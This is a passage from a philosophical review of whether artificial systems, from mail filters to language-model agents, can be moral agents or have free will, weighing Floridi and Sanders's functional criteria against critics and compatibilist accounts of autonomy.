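and observes that *f* changes over time. (Because the draw is random, *f* gives the probability of each move.) The person who opens the boxes observes

$$\text{move} = F(\text{position}, \text{beads}),$$

and *F* stays the same while the beads change. We can redescribe any program that stores what it has learned in this way, so it will stop being adaptable once we include its stored values among the observables.

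Floridi and Sanders think the spectator's level suits most modern software, because companies don't let users read the code. If a company published its code and its users studied it, the program would stop being an agent at the users' new level, although it would behave exactly as before. Floridi and Sanders can reply that this is no contradiction, because the program would still be an agent at the old level. But someone deciding how to treat the program needs to know which level to use, and whether the company keeps its code secret seems a poor basis for that choice.

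### Three devices at two levels

Suppose a small firm has a thermostat and two mail filters. The thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. The fixed filter blocks any message from an unknown sender that contains the word "invoice". Every night it also deletes blocked messages more than 30 days old.

The learning filter deletes old messages in the same way, but it gives each suspicious word a weight and blocks a message if the weights add up to more than 5. At first "invoice" has a weight of 4 and "urgent" 3, so when the firm's plumber sends an urgent invoice, it scores 7 and the filter blocks it. The office manager marks the message as genuine. The filter then takes 1 off both weights, so the plumber's next urgent invoice scores 3 + 2 = 5 and gets through.

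At the user's level, the observables for the thermostat are the temperature and whether the heating is on. For the filters, over three months, they are the messages that arrive, where each one goes and which ones the manager marks as genuine. The designer's level adds the code and all the stored values.

| Device | Level | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | User's | Yes | No | No | No |
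| Thermostat | Designer's | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fixed filter | User's | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed filter | Designer's | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Learning filter | User's | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning filter | Designer's | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The filters count as autonomous because no message prompts the nightly deletion. This criterion requires little, since any device with a built-in timer could meet it. A device can even seem autonomous because we are observing too little. A visitor who sees the thermostat's light go on and off but doesn't know the temperature sees it change state without a stimulus. If we add the temperature to the observables, the thermostat counts as interactive and no longer as autonomous.

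At the user's level, the two filters differ only in adaptability. The learning filter is an agent because the manager can teach it to let the plumber's invoices through.

### Good and evil as a threshold

Floridi and Sanders call an action "morally qualifiable" if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and they define a moral agent as an agent capable of such actions. They imagine watching two agents, H and W, through a security camera in a hospital. Both respond to the patient's condition, change their plans and learn from earlier treatments. H kills the patient, whereas W would have cured her. One is a human and the other is a machine, but the camera doesn't show which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that if we cannot tell them apart by their observable behaviour, we should accept both as moral agents.

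Mail filters qualify too, because people value their e-mail and can suffer if they lose it. Floridi and Sanders use a threshold to judge whether an agent is good or evil. A threshold function takes the values of the observables and returns a number. People make an ethical judgement to set the highest acceptable number, called the tolerance. The agent is morally good if all its actions keep the number within the tolerance, and evil if any action does not.

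For the firm's filters, the function could be the share of genuine messages that a filter blocks each month:

$$T(m) = \frac{\text{genuine messages blocked in month } m}{\text{genuine messages received in month } m}$$

Suppose the firm sets a tolerance of 1 per cent, and each filter receives 1,000 genuine messages a month. The learning filter blocks 30 of them in January, 12 in February and 6 in March, so *T* falls from 3 per cent to 1.2 per cent and then 0.6 per cent. Because it exceeded the tolerance in the first two months, it counts as evil over the whole period, even though it was within the tolerance by March. The fixed filter blocks 8 genuine messages every month, or 0.8 per cent. It is always within the tolerance, but it does not count as good because it isn't an agent.

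It seems strange to call the filter that learned from its mistakes evil while giving the other no moral assessment. Floridi and Sanders could partly address this by allowing a learning period, as they do when they adapt Menace to a commercial game. But the verdict would still depend on how the firm set up the measurement. With a tolerance of 2 per cent over the whole quarter, the learning filter would count as good, because it blocked 48 of 3,000 genuine messages, or 1.6 per cent.

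The function also counts every message equally, although losing six newsletters matters less than losing one job offer. The firm could give important messages more weight, but it would then be making most of the moral judgements itself by choosing the weights and the tolerance. The threshold is a good way to state a standard that a machine should meet, and engineers could also use it for the fixed filter. But meeting the standard does not show that a machine is good in the same sense as a person.

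### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to scold a mail filter. They distinguish accountability from moral responsibility. An agent is accountable for a morally good or evil outcome if it is the source of that outcome. To be morally responsible, it must also have the right mental states.

Floridi and Sanders use "accountable" to mean little more than causally responsible for a morally significant outcome, and they apply it only to systems that meet the three criteria. The word usually suggests that someone has to explain or justify what she did, but in their sense a filter that loses a job offer is accountable even though nobody can demand an explanation from it.

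Floridi and Sanders regard the objection that machines can't be responsible as the only one with real strength. They reply that we often evaluate behaviour morally without assigning responsibility. Parents tell small children that hitting is wrong before the children are responsible for what they do. A search-and-rescue dog does something good when it finds a missing person, although the dog treats the search as a game. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother despite trying to avoid both, and Floridi and Sanders describe him as a moral agent without responsibility.

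These examples show that an agent's action can be morally evaluated even when the agent isn't responsible for it, but they give less support to the claim that a mail filter can be a moral agent. Oedipus didn't intend to kill his father, but he did intend to strike the man in front of him. The child means to hit her brother, and most people would say that the dog is trying to find someone. Each agent did something intentionally, as the standard view of action requires. Because all of them have minds, the examples cannot establish that something without a mind can be a moral agent.

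Floridi and Sanders suggest that people respond to an accountable program that causes harm by monitoring and modifying it, moving it to a disconnected part of the network or, in the worst case, deleting it without a backup. Antivirus software already offers similar options for infected files. They insist that this isn't punishment, any more than building higher banks punishes a river. But we can build the banks without calling the river accountable, so it isn't clear what we gain by calling the program accountable before we modify it.

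They answer that it allows us to stop looking for a guilty human being when there may not be one. Teams build software from components that other people wrote, managers' decisions may matter as much as programmers', and programs can interact in ways that nobody foresaw. This makes it hard to assign blame, but it doesn't require us to count the program as an agent. After a flood, investigators can conclude that nobody was to blame without concluding that the river was accountable. Stopping the search too soon is also dangerous, since a company might welcome the conclusion that its program was the moral source of the harm.

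### Purpose, intention and freedom

Floridi and Sanders answer the objection that machines have no purposes by saying that we could add goal-directed behaviour to the observables, and some machines would still qualify. This reply is convincing if having a purpose means only behaving in a goal-directed way. They leave purposes out of their criteria because they also want to include organizations and other groups whose behaviour may be hard to describe in terms of goals.

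They respond to the objection that a moral agent must mean to do what it does by arguing that we have no guaranteed access to mental states, even other people's. In their view, we should base our analysis on what we can observe and ask about intentions later, when we want to know who is responsible. They add that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could treat even people without thoughts or feelings as moral agents, because such people would still increase or reduce welfare.

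Floridi and Sanders conclude too quickly that because we can't see intentions, we should leave them out of the definition of agency. Juries decide whether a driver meant to hit someone by considering what she said beforehand, whether she braked and whether she knew the victim. Juries can be wrong, but their conclusions rest on evidence. The point about consequentialism would also apply to earthquakes, which reduce welfare but which Floridi and Sanders don't count as agents.

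They say that artificial agents are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic, meaning the same state can lead to more than one next state. They also say that these agents could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and could have chosen differently because they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive. They think this is enough, and that it lets them avoid debating whether determinism is true.

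But the objector is partly asking whether a machine *chooses* anything. And by their own account, a system may appear non-deterministic only because the observer lacks information. The office manager cannot predict exactly which messages the learning filter will block, but the designer can work it out from the weights. When people say that a person could have done otherwise, they do not usually mean a kind of freedom that disappears when someone reads the code.

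### The designer's table

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use levels of abstraction to argue against Floridi and Sanders. They compare the user's view of a program with its designer's and describe the program as controlled by a table. In the simplest case, the table lists the program's next action for each state and input.

The fixed mail filter has an unmodifiable table. A user might mistake a sophisticated program of this kind for a moral agent, but its designer can see that it only carries out instructions it did not write. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that the program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

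A program that can change its table is a harder case. The learning filter can change its weights but not its method of adjusting them, whereas a program with a fully modifiable table could presumably rewrite that method too. Grodzinsky and colleagues ask whether such a program could become so autonomous that its designer was no longer responsible for what it did. They answer that the designer retains strong moral responsibility, even if the program learns and has intentionality in ways that meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency.

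Floridi and Sanders have a good reply about responsibility, because they never said that holding a program accountable excuses its designer. In the mail example, the filter could be accountable for losing a job offer, and the designer could still be responsible for releasing a filter that lost so many messages.

They could also reply that the designer's view doesn't settle whether a machine is a moral agent. If neuroscientists could one day record everything in a person's brain that affects how she learns, they might find that she too applies a fixed rule to changing contents, like the operator of the matchboxes. Floridi and Sanders mention this possibility without endorsing it. If people would still be moral agents after such a discovery, a machine's lack of adaptability at the lowest level cannot show that it isn't one.

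Grodzinsky and colleagues could answer that nobody wrote a person's table. But then the important fact about the machine is that someone designed it, which has little to do with levels of abstraction. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä have argued that artificial agents cannot be responsible because they are designed and, like people who have been manipulated, are not really in control of what they do. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, disagrees, arguing that the mainstream theories of responsibility do not imply this. Even if Gudmunsen is right, a designer could remain responsible alongside the machine, just as an author who tells her literary agent to lie shares the blame.

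In *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, Lucas (2012) objects to Floridi and Sanders's choice of level. They sometimes describe a level as "natural" for a given system. Lucas denies that there are any natural levels and concludes that the one they use for morality is too artificial and too simple. Floridi and Sanders can answer that a level only has to be useful for a purpose. The user's level is useful to an office manager who wants to know whether marking messages will improve her filter. But to decide whom to blame for a lost message, we need to know who designed the filter, what the designer knew and who chose to install it, and the user's level omits all of this.

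### Performing the same function

In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, Johnson and Miller (2008) call Floridi and Sanders's work "seminal" but reject its conclusion. They distinguish between scientific models, which we test against the real things they are meant to describe, and operational models, which we judge by how useful they are for getting something done.

Suppose researchers write a program to model how doctors decide who should receive a kidney. If the program selects the same patients as the doctors but by a different process, it may be a poor scientific model. A hospital could still use it to allocate kidneys if it selected suitable patients, but its success would not show that it had weighed the patients' claims as a conscientious doctor does. A system may therefore perform the same function as a moral agent without being morally equivalent to one.

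Floridi and Sanders say only that people and machines can both be sources of good and evil. They never claim that a machine reaches its decisions as a person does, and they accept that the machine is not responsible. This answers the charge that they treat people and machines as morally equal in every respect.

It doesn't fix the argument about H and W, however. We can't tell the two apart because the security camera leaves out the features that might distinguish them. You may be unable to tell a wax apple from a real one through a shop window, but it doesn't follow that both are fruit. Before we conclude that H and W belong to the same moral category, we need some reason to think the camera shows everything relevant to that category.

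Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that making a commitment means having a position in a practice where other people can challenge what you say and impose sanctions on you. Two women may both say "I promise to pay you £100", but if one of them is an actor in a play, only the other has promised anything. Examining their words and tone of voice would not reveal the difference. Fenoglio concludes that no behavioural evidence about a system can show that it has such a position. He thinks language models lack one, but leaves open whether future institutions could give one to an artificial system.

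Floridi and Sanders could include the surroundings among the observables. If these included the stage, the audience and the custom of not suing actors for what their characters promise, the two women would no longer look the same. This seems the best way to defend a functional account, but it would add a fourth criterion about how other people treat the system, which a mail filter would probably fail.

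### Changing the meaning of "moral agent"

In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey objects that Floridi and Sanders have changed the meaning of "moral agency" by dropping the requirement of responsibility, which has traditionally been so closely associated with it. He suggests the term "quasi-moral agent" for a machine that can deliberate morally and that people expect to meet moral standards, but that cannot be morally responsible.

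Brey also considers keeping the requirement and arguing that some machines could meet it. Engineers could program a machine to explain the moral reasoning behind its decisions and to accept criticism from users, which might be a kind of accountability. Brey cites Bernd Stahl's reply that such a machine would still lack free will and could not feel praise or blame. Stahl thinks it could have quasi-responsibility at most.

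A new definition of moral agency cannot refute people who were using the old one. When Himma says that a moral agent must be capable of free choice, he isn't denying that a mail filter can cause harm and improve with use. Floridi and Sanders might defend their definition by saying that philosophers are free to redefine a term if the new definition is clear and useful. They do state theirs clearly, and they think the old one encourages the mistake of treating all moral evaluation as a matter of praise and blame.

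Brey's term "quasi-moral agent" excludes some things that Floridi and Sanders call moral agents. The learning mail filter is a moral agent on their definition, but it isn't a quasi-moral agent, because it only adds up the weights of words and doesn't assess whether blocking a message would be wrong. Brey would call it a moral factor, like a speed bump. "Quasi-moral agent" is useful for a machine that does something like moral reasoning, such as a program that compares the claims of two patients and explains its choice, if we think the machine isn't responsible for the result.

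### Language models and the three criteria

Researchers still use the 2004 criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) cites them in a discussion of AI agents in healthcare. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) applies the criteria to several kinds of AI and finds that systems based on large models arguably show the highest level of agency so far. These systems produce output without step-by-step guidance and adapt through user feedback and continued training.

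Adaptability is the hardest of these to assess. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) points out that a language model adjusts its responses to the conversation so far without changing its internal parameters, the numbers set by training. Suppose you tell a model to stop using bullet points, and it writes in paragraphs for the rest of the conversation. To you, it has changed its rule for answering questions, but to its developer, it has applied the same fixed function to a longer text that now includes your instruction. Like the matchbox machine, the model counts as adaptable for a spectator but not for someone who can see what it stores.

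Continued training changes the parameters, but for most models the developer carries it out between versions. Counting the developer as part of the system would make the system adaptable at a lower level too, but it would then include people, who are generally accepted to be capable of agency.

### Agency without intelligence

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, applies the earlier account to language models such as ChatGPT. He says they "do not think, reason or understand", because they work statistically on the form of a text and not on its meaning. But they can act successfully and learn to act better. He concludes that engineers have separated the ability to act from the need to be intelligent. A sea wave also affects the world, but it cannot learn to do so differently or better. The later paper therefore excludes the wave because it is not adaptable, much as the three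 criteria excluded the earthquake in the earlier account.

Floridi has continued to defend this view. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, he suggests that we stop debating whether AI really thinks and instead ask what kind of agents these systems are.

Under the new thesis, agency is what AI *is*, whereas in 2004 it was a status that some programs had at some levels of abstraction. Floridi also now makes a claim about what goes on inside the machines. The earlier paper was supposed to avoid the question of whether artificial agents have mental states, but saying that a language model understands nothing answers at least part of it.

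This claim is also difficult to support from observable behaviour. Floridi mentions that ChatGPT answered foolishly when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. He acknowledges that such errors tend not to last, since the models keep improving. If a model's mistakes were evidence that it didn't understand, its later successes should presumably count as some evidence that it does. Floridi can avoid this problem by relying on how the models work instead of how well they perform. But if their inner workings are relevant to intelligence, his critics can ask why they aren't relevant to agency.

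*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* disputes both halves of the thesis, denying that language models lack intelligence and questioning whether they are agents. It recommends a narrower concept of agency, on which an agent is something that things can be "up to". For example, it is up to you whether you accept a job, and you could ask for more time to decide. It is doubtful that anything is up to a mail filter in this way, however well it learns.

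Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature, including Floridi's 2023 paper, assumes that artificial systems are agents without asking whether artificial agency is possible. This is slightly unfair to Floridi, who refers back to the 2004 paper, where he and Sanders defended criteria for agency. But unless meeting those criteria is enough for agency, they don't show that artificial agency is possible, and Wong would want someone to prove that it is enough.

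PhilTech Talks' *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, the abstract of a talk, observes that both Floridi and the computer scientist Stuart Russell define AI in terms of agency, and recommends a more modest definition that leaves open whether AI technologies are agents. This seems wise, because otherwise a philosopher who denied that language models are agents would have to say that they aren't AI.

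### More than causing, less than choosing

Functional agency is more demanding than causal agency. An antiseptic, a speed bump and a landmine all affect what happens, but none of them learns from its interactions. Functional agency is less demanding than moral autonomy, because a filter that learns qualifies even though it doesn't choose freely or act for reasons.

Functional agency doesn't fit neatly between the other senses. The fixed mail filter is a surrogate agent because it performs a task on the firm's behalf, but it isn't a functional agent because it cannot learn. A cat that becomes better at stalking birds is a functional agent but acts on nobody's behalf. Floridi and Sanders's account has the advantage of including the cat, which had no obvious place in Johnson and Noorman's three senses. However, the account does not explain what the cat and a person have in common that the filter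 lacks, such as wanting something.

Adaptability is the most useful part of the account for engineers. A firm that buys a filter that learns from its users cannot rely on the manufacturer's tests from before the sale, because the filter's rules will soon change. Someone has to keep measuring how many genuine messages it blocks. The firm should also check the fixed filter occasionally, because the messages people send it change even though its rule does not.

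## The third sense in morals: choosing freely how to act

An office manager may say that her mail filter ought to have let the plumber's invoice through, but she means only that it should work better. If her assistant had deleted the invoice out of spite, she would mean that he should have chosen differently. Johnson and Noorman think that this stronger "ought" applies only to beings with moral autonomy, the capacity to choose freely, and for reasons, how to act. Their argument that humans have this capacity and artefacts do not runs roughly as follows:

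1. A being can have an obligation to do something only if it can do it. Philosophers express this as "ought implies can".
2. Moral rules therefore make sense only for beings that can freely choose how to act.
3. Humans think, decide and then act for reasons, and their intentional behaviour is "outside the ordinary realm of material causality".
4. Artefacts do not act for reasons. Causes produce their behaviour, whether or not it is deterministic.
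5. Humans therefore have moral autonomy, and artefacts do not.
6. Moral autonomy is the basis for giving a being certain rights and holding it responsible.
7. Anyone who attributes moral autonomy to a machine because it resembles a human in some respect has therefore turned a metaphor into a claim of status.

Few people would dispute the first step, since there is no point in telling a man who is falling off a ladder where he ought to land. This step doesn't exclude machines, because in one sense a self-driving car can stop at a crossing. Its brakes work and its software can apply them. To exclude the car, Johnson and Noorman need the second step, which requires the ability to choose as well as the ability to stop. Johnson had defended a similar claim in 2006 by pointing out that almost all moral theories take choice for granted. Even utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences,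 urge people to choose the actions that have the best results.

### Kant on laws and the idea of a law

Johnson and Noorman trace the idea to Immanuel Kant, who distinguished things that behave according to natural law from beings that act according to their conception of a law. A dropped coin falls according to the law of gravity without having any idea of it, and cannot do otherwise. A shopkeeper who gives a child the right change because she thinks cheating is wrong is acting on her idea of a rule, and she could have broken that rule.

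Kant meant more by "autonomy" than Johnson and Noorman do. He thought an autonomous will gives the moral law to itself, so someone who is honest only because she fears the police is not acting autonomously. She is acting autonomously in Johnson and Noorman's sense, as long as she chooses freely and for a reason.

Kant also believed that every event we can observe has a cause, including the movement of the shopkeeper's hand. To allow for freedom, he distinguished the world as it appears to us from the world as it is in itself, the "noumenal" world, which we cannot know. The idea of behaviour outside ordinary causality may come from this distinction.

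AI agents complicate the contrast between the coin and the shopkeeper. Suppose a travel agent program has the written instruction "Never spend more than £500". If someone deletes the sentence, the program behaves differently, so its behaviour depends on a statement of the rule, unlike the coin's. Calling the sentence just another cause of what the program does wouldn't distinguish the program from the shopkeeper, because a neuroscientist could say the same about the shopkeeper's memory of being told not to cheat. To distinguish them, we would need to explain what it takes to grasp a rule, and the contrast between reasons and causes doesn't explain that.

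### John, Jack and the free-will objection

Davidson held that a person's reason for acting can also be a cause of the action. On his view, Larry's desire for a haircut was both his reason for going to the barber and a cause of his going. If Davidson was right, showing that a machine's behaviour has causes does not show that the machine has no reasons.

Johnson accepted something like this in 2006. She described an action as behaviour that an agent's mental states cause, and that we can explain by reasons as well as causes. She located human freedom in one of these mental states, the "intending to act". In her example, John and Jack have identical beliefs and desires. Each thinks Mary is about to do something reprehensible, wants her to stop, and sees a gun at hand. John shoots and Jack doesn't, because only John forms an intending to act, which comes from his freedom. She admitted that this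 is "somewhat mysterious", but said that morality and accountability are coherent only because of this "mysterious, non-deterministic aspect" of moral agency.

Tollon objects that this brings "metaphysical baggage" into the debate about machines. His objection uses some terms from the philosophy of free will. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. *Incompatibilists* think that if determinism is true, nobody acts freely. *Libertarians* are incompatibilists who think that people do act freely, and that determinism is therefore false. (The name has nothing to do with libertarian politics.) *Compatibilists* think that people can act freely even if determinism is true, for example when they do what they have decided to do and nobody is forcing them.

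According to Tollon, Johnson assumes that libertarianism is true, although many philosophers reject it. If machines need this kind of freedom to be moral agents, we would first have to find out whether humans have it, and he thinks that question may be intractable.

This is a fair description of the 2006 paper. The example of John and Jack also shows why libertarianism is controversial. If nothing about the two men explains why only John fired, it seems to be luck that he did, and it is hard to see why we should blame him for bad luck. If we add that Jack has a horror of violence, we can explain the difference, but we do so with another fact about Jack's mind and no longer need indeterminism.

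Indeterminism doesn't separate people from machines either. Johnson considers the suggestion that neural networks are non-deterministic, and replies that they are not free in the way humans are. She then says it may be more accurate to say that we have no way of knowing whether their non-determinism is or will be like ours. Yet she concludes that computers can *never* be autonomous moral agents. Such uncertainty can't support "never", so her conclusion has to rest on her other reason, that computers have no mental states.

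It is less clear that the 2014 chapter assumes libertarianism. Johnson and Noorman allow that machines may be non-deterministic but still deny that machines act for reasons, so they must think machines lack something other than indeterminism. They decline to discuss whether autonomy can be reduced to something simpler, such as physical processes, but a few pages later they answer that question without giving an argument. They say that responsibility has "traditionally, and non-reductively" gone with a kind of autonomy that artefacts don't have, and that reducing this autonomy to something artefacts could have would violate something fundamental.

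This criticism of the chapter is better than the charge of libertarianism, because one can reject reduction without being a libertarian. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) treats free will as a feature of agents rather than of the physical processes that make them up, but thinks it is compatible with determinism.

### From metaphor to status

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists hope to explain human autonomy as a series of computations. If they succeed, engineers could write a program that carries out the same computations, and some people expect that we would then have to give the machine rights. Johnson and Noorman reply that the program would only simulate moral autonomy.

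Whether this matters depends on what the program simulates. A simulated fire burns nothing, but a program that simulates a clerk adding up a bill does add it up. Johnson and Noorman do not explain why simulating a choice is more like simulating a fire than simulating addition.

They are right that we can't infer that software is responsible for its choices from the fact that it is useful to talk *as if* it made them. But we can also argue for machine autonomy by saying what makes people autonomous and then checking whether a machine meets the same conditions. Tollon mentions the minimum voting age, which one can justify by saying that people should vote only when they are mature enough to make an informed choice. On this view, young people get the vote because they have acquired a capacity, not because they resemble voters. If a machine had the capacity for moral autonomy, we could no longer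 be accused of relying on a metaphor, so the seventh step cannot support the fifth.

Johnson and Noorman also point out that a change in machines' status would affect how we use them. At present we can treat an artefact merely as a means, and we don't expect it to act on its own motives or account for its decisions. That is a good reason to think carefully before trying to build an autonomous machine, but it isn't evidence about whether someone has already built one.

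### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

Tollon suggests that autonomy might be the ability to act in accordance with one's aims, to govern oneself, or to act without coercion or manipulation. He leaves developing such an account to other philosophers. Compatibilists had already developed several for human beings, and we can ask what they imply about AI agents.

Harry Frankfurt proposed one of the best-known accounts of free action in 1971. He distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about other desires. On his account, an unwilling addict who wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire does not act freely when he takes it. Someone who reflects on her wish to help a neighbour, approves of it and acts on it is free in the sense that matters, even if determinism is true. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) groups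 Frankfurt's theory with other accounts on which an agent is autonomous if its actions fit its "real self".

*Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that uses a language model to play Minecraft. An automatic curriculum gives it tasks, and it improves each attempt using feedback from the game, error messages and a check on whether it has succeeded. If we ascribe desires to it at all, we might say that it wants to complete its current task. But it doesn't check whether the task is worth wanting to complete. In this respect it resembles what Frankfurt called a "wanton", a being that acts on its desires without caring which of them moves it.

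An AI agent could come closer to meeting Frankfurt's condition. Suppose a travel booking program keeps choosing hotels from one large chain. It reviews its bookings once a week, and one day it writes in a file, "I favour this chain too much. Look at independent hotels first." It reads the file before each new booking, and its choices change. The program's assessment of its own tendency has changed that tendency, which is roughly what a second-order desire does.

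We could secretly replace the note with one that recommends the chain, to test whether the program has a settled view about which tendency should guide it. If it accepts the new note as readily as the old one, it has no such view. If it objects that the note conflicts with its reasons for changing, and keeps looking at independent hotels, there is a better case that it has one. This experiment could provide some evidence about autonomy as Frankfurt understands it, though it could not detect Johnson's mysterious freedom.

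### Responding to reasons and owning the mechanism

In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a different account, in which people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. This requires the mechanism that produces the action, such as ordinary deliberation, to respond to reasons and to be the agent's own.

A mechanism responds to reasons if the agent would recognize, in an intelligible pattern, reasons for acting differently, including some moral ones, and would act on such a reason in at least some circumstances. A man who washes his hands before cooking but would stop to help a fallen child meets this requirement, while a man who washes them compulsively and would carry on even if the house were on fire does not.

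We can try the same test on the travel agent program. Suppose it has chosen a hotel for a customer. We could tell it that the customer uses a wheelchair and the hotel has no lift, or that the owner has been withholding his staff's wages. If the program reconsiders when it is given facts like these, but not when it is told that the lobby is green, it responds to reasons, including a moral one. If it changes its choice when we list the same hotels in a different order, it is also responding to something that isn't a reason. People do this too, so we should look for a reasonable pattern rather than perfection.

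Ownership is likely to be harder for the program to achieve. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, an agent makes a mechanism its own by taking responsibility for it. The agent must see itself as the source of what it does, accept that other people may fairly praise or blame it, and base this view on appropriate evidence. Children learn to do this gradually, partly because their parents treat them as responsible.

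When the customer complains about the lift, the program may apologize and say that the mistake was its own, but this isn't enough to show that it has taken responsibility. If it would apologize just as readily for another program's booking, it doesn't distinguish its own actions from anyone else's. If it has no record of the conversation the next day and books the same hotel for another customer in a wheelchair, it hasn't taken responsibility in any lasting way. Engineers could correct the second fault by giving it a better memory. The first is harder to rule out, because training might produce polite apologies whether or not a program keeps track of what it did.

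### Functional free will

List proposes a simpler test, with three conditions that he considers necessary and sufficient for free will, perhaps after some fine-tuning:

- *Intentional agency*: the system pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: there are different things it could do.
- *Causal control*: its beliefs, desires and similar states are what make the difference to its actions.

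List points out that courts rely on much the same conditions when they distinguish a planned crime from harm someone causes while sleepwalking. To find out whether a machine meets them, he adapts Daniel Dennett's method of asking whether we can explain the machine well by treating it as an agent. He doesn't think being made of mindless parts counts against a machine, because human beings are made of cells that have no minds either.

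The second condition seems to conflict with determinism, since a deterministic machine can do only one thing. List replies that we have to ask what is possible for an agent, described in terms of its goals and options, not what is possible for its particles. He discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly said he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church. Dennett took this as a free choice by someone with no alternative. List thinks Luther had an alternative but could not have taken it without abandoning his values.

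List reports that Martela (2025), who uses the same three conditions, attributes free will to agents based on language models. Martela calls this "functional free will", as distinct from "physical free will". List himself does not claim that any current AI system has free will. He considers Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own but avoids the distinction because it may suggest that functional free will is an inferior kind.

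The travel agent program seems to support Martela's view. We can explain its booking by saying that it was looking for a cheap hotel near the beach. Several hotels were available, and it would have booked a different one if its goal had been a quiet place. *Voyager*'s agent may also meet Martela's conditions.

But these conditions don't require anything specifically moral. A cat stalking a bird pursues a goal, could go after a different bird, and controls what it does, yet nobody blames it. List says only that people often regard free will as a precondition for moral responsibility, and a precondition may not be enough. So Martela could be right that some AI agents have functional free will, and Johnson and Noorman could also be right that none has moral autonomy, since by that they mean the kind of freedom that makes a being responsible.

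### Sampling and choosing

Keshet argues that language models do not have free will even on a compatibilist understanding of it. His argument has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency", which means that an agent's actions express commitments for which it can answer.
2. This kind of agency requires thoughts that are meaningful to the agent itself, and the capacity to regard its actions as its own.
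3. Such agency is what free will amounts to, as far as responsibility is concerned.
4. Models based on the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, have neither the thoughts nor the capacity.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The title of his paper, *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, refers to the way a model produces text. At each step, it gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and converts the scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

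$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T*, the "temperature", is a number that the people running the model can set. The system then picks a token at random according to these probabilities.

Suppose a shop uses a model to decide whether a customer should get a refund, and only two tokens are possible: "yes", with a score of 2, and "no", with a score of 1. Given the same customer with the same case for a refund, the model will answer "yes" 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5. If the shop sets the system to always pick the token with the highest score, it will answer "yes" every time.

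Keshet concludes that random variation is not choice, which seems clearly right. Two copies of the model could compute identical scores and give opposite answers, just as John and Jack have identical beliefs and desires but act differently. Nobody would say that the copy that refused the refund did so freely, which makes it even harder to see how indeterminism could explain John's freedom.

However, a model that always picks the highest-scoring token doesn't sample, so the point about sampling can't show that models never choose. If anything in the system counts as choosing, it is the processing that gives "yes" a higher score when the customer has a receipt. Keshet argues that this processing isn't responsive to reasons either, because statistical correlations govern it. He says the same about reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. They may compare several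 solutions, he argues, but they select one by its likelihood, its consistency or an external score rather than by recognizing that there is a better reason for it.

This doesn't settle the matter, because "statistical" describes how a mechanism works, while Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns what it responds to. Describing a shopkeeper's brain entirely in terms of cells and electrical signals wouldn't show that she ignores reasons. Keshet would need to show that the model's answers fail to follow reasons in an intelligible pattern, which experiments could investigate.

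His account of training is also incomplete. He says that models learn to predict the next token in human text, and that sampling plays no part in their training. This is true of the first stage, but companies now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever led to successful ones. Learning from success doesn't show that a model has free will, since matchboxes can do it too, but it does mean that we can't dismiss everything a model does as a reflection of patterns in human writing.

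Keshet is more persuasive about commitment. A model may produce a statement that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another. He thinks it cannot reconcile the two or treat either as binding. We could call a person who did this a hypocrite, because we would assume she had a view and had failed to live up to it. The travel agent program's apology raised a similar doubt about whether any of the program's output commits it to acting differently.

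Keshet and Martela disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Martela asks whether a system has goals, options and control over what it does, while Keshet asks whether it stands by what it has done and can answer for it. An AI agent could meet Martela's criteria without meeting Keshet's.

### Being made to have certain values

Even if an AI agent responded to reasons and took responsibility for its decisions, its developers would still have decided, at least in outline, what it should value. Hakli and Mäkelä's comparison between designed machines and manipulated people suggests that this would rule out autonomy.

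Gudmunsen discusses the best-known case of manipulation, from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who enjoys working extremely hard. Beth has a more varied life and works less, which disappoints her dean. The dean has a team of scientists alter Beth's mind so that she has the same values as Ann. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully approves of it. Her desires fit together as well as Ann's and she is just as responsive to reasons, but many philosophers think that only Ann is autonomous. If they are right, autonomy depends partly on how people acquired their values. Frankfurt disagreed, and said there was "no paradox" in supposing that a manipulator might create a morally free agent.

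A common reply to Hakli and Mäkelä is that none of us chose our genes or upbringing. They answer that the problem is that the machine's choices don't come from authentic goals and values of its own, not that something determined its values. As Gudmunsen points out, they still need to explain why values from parents and evolution can be authentic when values from engineers cannot.

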